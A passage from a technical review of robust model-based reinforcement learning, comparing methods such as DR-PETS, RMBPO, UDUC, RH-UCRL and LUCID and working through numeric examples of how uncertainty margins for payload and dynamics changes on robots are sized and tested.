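Solving the nested problem exactly is impractical with neural networks. Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues (2025), in *DR-PETS*, approximate a related problem for PETS, the planner that averages rewards over the members of an ensemble. Their adversary may move the members away from their fitted dynamics, as long as the root mean square distance they move is at most ε. This defines a Wasserstein ball around the ensemble. If ε is small enough for returns to change linearly with the model, the worst case is

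average return over the members − ε × √(average squared sensitivity)

A member's sensitivity is the size of the gradient of its predicted return with respect to its dynamics. Suppose one plan has an average return of 10 and a sensitivity of 6 in every member, and another has a return of 9 and a sensitivity of 2. The planner chooses the less sensitive plan when ε exceeds 0.25.

This penalty can lower the value of an action even when all the ensemble members agree, which a disagreement penalty can't do. In the earlier payload example, A, B and C all predicted 6 for the safe action. DR-PETS would give that action less than 6 if a small change in the dynamics could reduce its return. But the penalty measures sensitivity to the most harmful small change, and a payload may alter the dynamics in a different way or by a large amount. The planner's score is not a guaranteed lower bound because it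 relies on a linear approximation, although Jesawada and colleagues describe the method as certifying robustness.

Jesawada and colleagues trained five networks on each of two simulated systems and then changed one physical parameter of each system. On a pendulum with a normal mass of 1 kg, DR-PETS differed only marginally from PETS, earning slightly higher rewards above 1 kg. On a cart-pole with a normal pole length of 0.5 m, the performance of both methods fell sharply beyond 0.6 m, but less steeply for DR-PETS. They report no radius with these results, so it is unclear how much protection the planner was set to provide.

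### An adversary on top of the learned model

*Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) describes an earlier version of RMBPO, which trains a second network, the adversary, to make the learned model's predictions worse for the policy. The adversary receives the state, the action and the predicted mean and variance, and outputs a changed mean and variance. Its loss is the KL divergence from the original prediction plus η times a term that lowers the policy's value. This KL penalty applies at every simulated state, whereas RAMBO's data-fit term applies only to recorded transitions. The penalty therefore keeps the adversary close to the learned model even far from the data, and the adversary can also change predictions where data are plentiful.

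If the predicted standard deviation σ is fixed, moving the mean by d gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). The adversary can therefore move noisy variables much further than precise ones for the same KL divergence. In a study of the one-legged hopper, the adversary changed the angular velocities of the torso, thigh and leg by hundredths of a radian per second, but changed positions and joint angles by only millionths of a unit. The torso turned faster and the leg joints more slowly, which should make the robot harder to control.

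The hopper's simulator has no noise, so Herremans and colleagues added some to the robot's actions to make the uncertainty set well defined. The shape of their margin therefore probably depends on this artificial noise as well as on the training objective. The method still did better than ordinary MBPO in most tests with changed mass, friction or action noise, though these tests used only three training runs per method. Its results often fell between those of non-robust methods and those of RARL, whose adversary can disturb the simulator itself.

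The 2026 planner of Herremans and colleagues instead adds its margin at run time and uses the same distance limit for every prediction, however noisy the prediction is. They tested the planner on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with changed damping and gear ratios, and on the hopper with changed torso mass and friction. It reduced the performance loss on both.

On Reacher, the planner improves on the original policy only with the ensemble's cut-off. Shifting a predicted state can take a rollout into regions where the model is unreliable, so adding a margin for deployment shift can make estimation error worse.

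The perturbations mattered more on the hopper than on Reacher, where planning without them gave a substantial part of the improvement. On the hopper, longer rollouts and a larger radius each helped up to a point. Herremans and colleagues chose rollouts of 40 steps because model errors grew explosively beyond about 70.

### Training the members to differ

A designer can also build the margin into the ensemble. Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker (2024), in *UDUC*, start from the concern that members may collapse onto nearly the same prediction. Their loss for one member and one recorded transition is

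L(recorded next state) + log Σ exp(−L(x)/τ)

Here L is the usual negative log-likelihood loss, and the sum runs over the recorded next state and the next states x that the ensemble predicts. The added term penalizes a member for assigning high probability to the other members' predictions. The temperature τ controls the balance between fitting the data and differing from the other members.

If all the samples equal the recorded next state, the loss reduces to (1 − 1/τ) × L plus a constant. This halves the pull towards the data at τ = 2 and removes it at τ = 1. Suppose instead that the recorded next state is 10, another member predicts 9, τ is 2, and the variance is fixed at 1. With only these two samples in the sum, the loss is lowest when the member predicts about 10.3, which is past the recorded value and further from the other member's prediction.

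UDUC can therefore spread the members apart even where data are plentiful, which ordinary training doesn't do. However, the direction of the spread depends on the other members' predictions, not on how the robot might change. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the loss as robust optimisation over test dynamics near the training dynamics, but the maximum in their formula selects the nearby dynamics that the model fits best. Policy training uses a random member at each step, so it doesn't target the worst case either.

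The evaluation of UDUC used the Real-World Reinforcement Learning benchmark, with a walker that had to stand or walk and a humanoid that had to walk. All training was in the unchanged simulators. The tests then varied one parameter at a time over a wide range. For instance, the walker's joint damping went from its normal value of 0.1 up to 10, and its contact friction, normally 0.7, went from 0.01 to 2.0.

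UDUC did better than MBPO and two other ways of regularising the ensemble under most of these changes. Its advantage was clearest when the walker's joint damping or the humanoid's head size changed. All the methods ended training with almost the same reward in the unchanged simulator, so the added diversity did little to reduce reward there.

This is direct evidence that changing how an ensemble is trained can help under deployment shift, but it doesn't show whether worst-case selection helps, because the policy never trained against the worst member.

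A simpler cart-pole test shows what the members learned. Each of the nine members was a set of physical equations with its own pole mass and length. Ordinary training kept these values near the true ones, while UDUC spread them to about 8 times the true mass and twice the true length. Robustness was best at an intermediate temperature. The equations kept every member physically possible, a restriction that a neural network does not have.

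### Optimism about ignorance, pessimism about disturbances

Double pessimism makes sense when the designer can't collect more data. If the agent can still practise, avoiding everything unfamiliar prevents it from learning. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the two gaps in opposite ways. Their method, RH-UCRL, learns how the next state depends on the agent's action and on a disturbance chosen by an adversary, such as a push or a change in mass. For each state variable, the dynamics may be anything of the form

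μ + β × η × σ, with η between −1 and 1

where μ is the ensemble's mean prediction, σ measures the members' disagreement and β sets the width. The agent's policy is the best one against the worst disturbance, assuming the most favourable η. The adversary then picks its disturbance assuming the least favourable η. Both act in the real system, and the new data shrink σ. At the end, the method returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate.

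Suppose a new manoeuvre has a return somewhere between 5 and 11, and a familiar one has a return of 7. The worst disturbance lowers the return of the new manoeuvre by 2 and that of the familiar one by 1. Under double pessimism, the agent assumes the lowest return for the new manoeuvre, so it compares 3 with 6 and keeps the familiar one. Under RH-UCRL, it assumes the highest return, so it compares 9 with 6 and tries the new one. If the new manoeuvre's undisturbed return turns out to be 6, the disturbance lowers it to 4, and the agent goes back to the familiar manoeuvre.

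Curi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall tends to zero for some classes of models. The proof requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that the true next state, apart from noise, lies within β × σ of the prediction everywhere. The bound also contains a constant raised to the power of the episode length. If the constant is 2 and an episode has 100 steps, this factor exceeds 10³⁰.

The tests of RH-UCRL measured worst-case returns by freezing each trained policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case results overall on six simulated robots and was the only method that kept an inverted pendulum upright against the new adversary. In the tests with changed masses, one variant's adversary quickly settled on a small pendulum mass and never tried another. The policy then did poorly at other masses, so a margin can fail even with a strong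 adversary if training covers too few variations.

The method applies disturbances during training, so the designer does not have to guess how the dynamics respond to them. This requires a system that the designer can disturb safely. The designer would have to test a car's brakes on different road surfaces, for example, because an offline dataset from one surface can't replace those tests.

### Disturbances inside a learned model

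When a robot works from camera images, the designer can't specify a range of friction or mass in the learned latent state, so Seo and Bajcsy let LUCID's adversary change the parameters of the predicted latent distribution instead. The next table shows the effect of halving or doubling the calibrated KL radius for the simulated car. Each cell gives the share of unsafe states missed, followed by the share of safe states marked unsafe.

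| Uncertainty set | Steering flips | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the radius | 13.6% / 1.1% | 27.1% / 0.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 4.6% / 3.7% | 6.6% / 2.3% |
| Twice the radius | 2.2% / 12.6% | 0.7% / 73.3% |
| Calibrated, unusual states allowed | 0.1% / 38.1% | 0.0% / 75.9% |

When the test includes pushes, halving the margin makes an otherwise useful filter miss a quarter of the dangers, and doubling it makes the filter reject most safe states. Calibration avoided both errors here only because the held-out trajectories contained the same disturbances as the test.

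In another test, a simulated robot arm slid one block onto another while the block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful action sequences, each under 20 physical settings. With LUCID's filter, 77 sequences avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 for a filter based on the nominal model. The robot completed the task at almost the same overall rate with both filters, 34% and 31%. The world model had learned from data in which these properties varied, so the adversary could reproduce their effects. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the adversary can't produce outcomes the world model has never learned to represent.

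*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates whole trajectories by gradually removing noise. CVaR is used to steer generation, so the agent trains on adverse trajectories that are rare or unexplored in the training environment. The method did better than other robust methods on several simulated robots when the model was wrong. Steering can make rare events common in the generated trajectories, but it provides no information about the mass of a future payload.

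### The size and shape of the margin

Even a margin of the right size does not make the policy more robust if it lowers every action's value equally. It makes the forecast more cautious, but the ranking of the actions stays the same. In the example with models A, B and C, the policy would still choose the safe action even if the payload harmed only that action.

The effect of a 15 kg payload on the 19 kg robot is hard to capture with a simple ball because it depends on the force applied. If acceleration is force divided by mass, the payload reduces acceleration by 0.46 m/s² at a force of 20 newtons and by 4.6 m/s² at 200 newtons. A ball of fixed size that covers both cases also lets the adversary accelerate the robot by 4.6 m/s² when no force is acting, although the payload would then have no effect. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the required KL radius is 0.43 at 20 newtons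 and 43 at 200. A set defined by masses from 19 to 34 kg contains the change at every force without allowing arbitrary pushes.

Small margins at each step can also leave the distribution of visited states almost unrestricted over a whole episode. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) bounds this change for policies that learn from demonstrations in one environment. If every transition distribution may change by a total variation distance of at most ε, the discounted distribution of visited states changes by at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.99, close to the largest possible distance of 1. A set that allows every state distribution within the bound includes many that no system could produce. The paper therefore offers a second version that allows only state distributions that some possible dynamics could produce, which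 is less cautious but takes more computation.

Without data from the deployed system, the best justification for a margin is knowledge of what can change. A load rating gives a range of masses, and a maintenance limit gives a range of wear. Records from similar systems can help too. Suppose a designer trains a model on one robot and measures its largest prediction error on each of 19 others. If the next robot is exchangeable with those 19, its error exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/20. A margin set to the largest of the 19 errors therefore covers ordinary variation between units, but not a new kind of payload.

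In practice, designers mostly tune the margin. Herremans and colleagues set η to 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.004 for the hopper and 0.001 for the walker in their 2024 experiments. For the 2026 planner, they raised the radius from 0.01 until performance in the unchanged system collapsed, then made the ensemble's cut-off stricter, and repeated both steps until robustness stopped improving. The collapse shows how much caution the planner can tolerate, not how much the system will change. Measuring robustness also requires testing under changed conditions, which the designer has to choose first.

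### What a few measurements would add

A few measurements from the deployed system help most when the designer knows what kind of change to look for. In the simple payload model, one number, 1/mass, describes the whole change. With noise of 0.5 m/s² and a force of 20 newtons, ten transitions separate the loaded robot from the unloaded one by about 2.9 standard errors. With 100 transitions, an estimate centred on the true mass would have a 95% interval of about 29 to 41 kg. Since the rated maximum is 34 kg, this narrows the margin from 19–34 kg to 29–34 kg. EPOpt's refitting step similarly uses measurements from the deployed system to re-estimate several physical parameters at once.

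A neural network without such parameters needs more data, because a measurement on a flat floor may reveal little about how the loaded robot recovers from a stumble. Dai and colleagues used about 30 minutes of data for each new condition.

A designer with too few measurements to refit the model can still use them to test the margin. If 60 independent transitions all fall inside the uncertainty set, the designer can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of transitions under the same policy and conditions fall outside it. At a 5% rate, an episode of 100 steps could still include five transitions outside the set. Consecutive transitions usually depend on each other, so in practice the test needs more than 60.

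The designer can also use transitions outside the set to choose the shape of the margin. Prediction errors that grow in proportion to the applied force suggest a change in mass, while errors that appear only when a foot touches the ground suggest a change in friction or in the floor. The designer has to collect the first measurements with a policy that can run on the changed system without damaging it, so a policy trained with a wide margin may be useful even if a less cautious one later replaces it.
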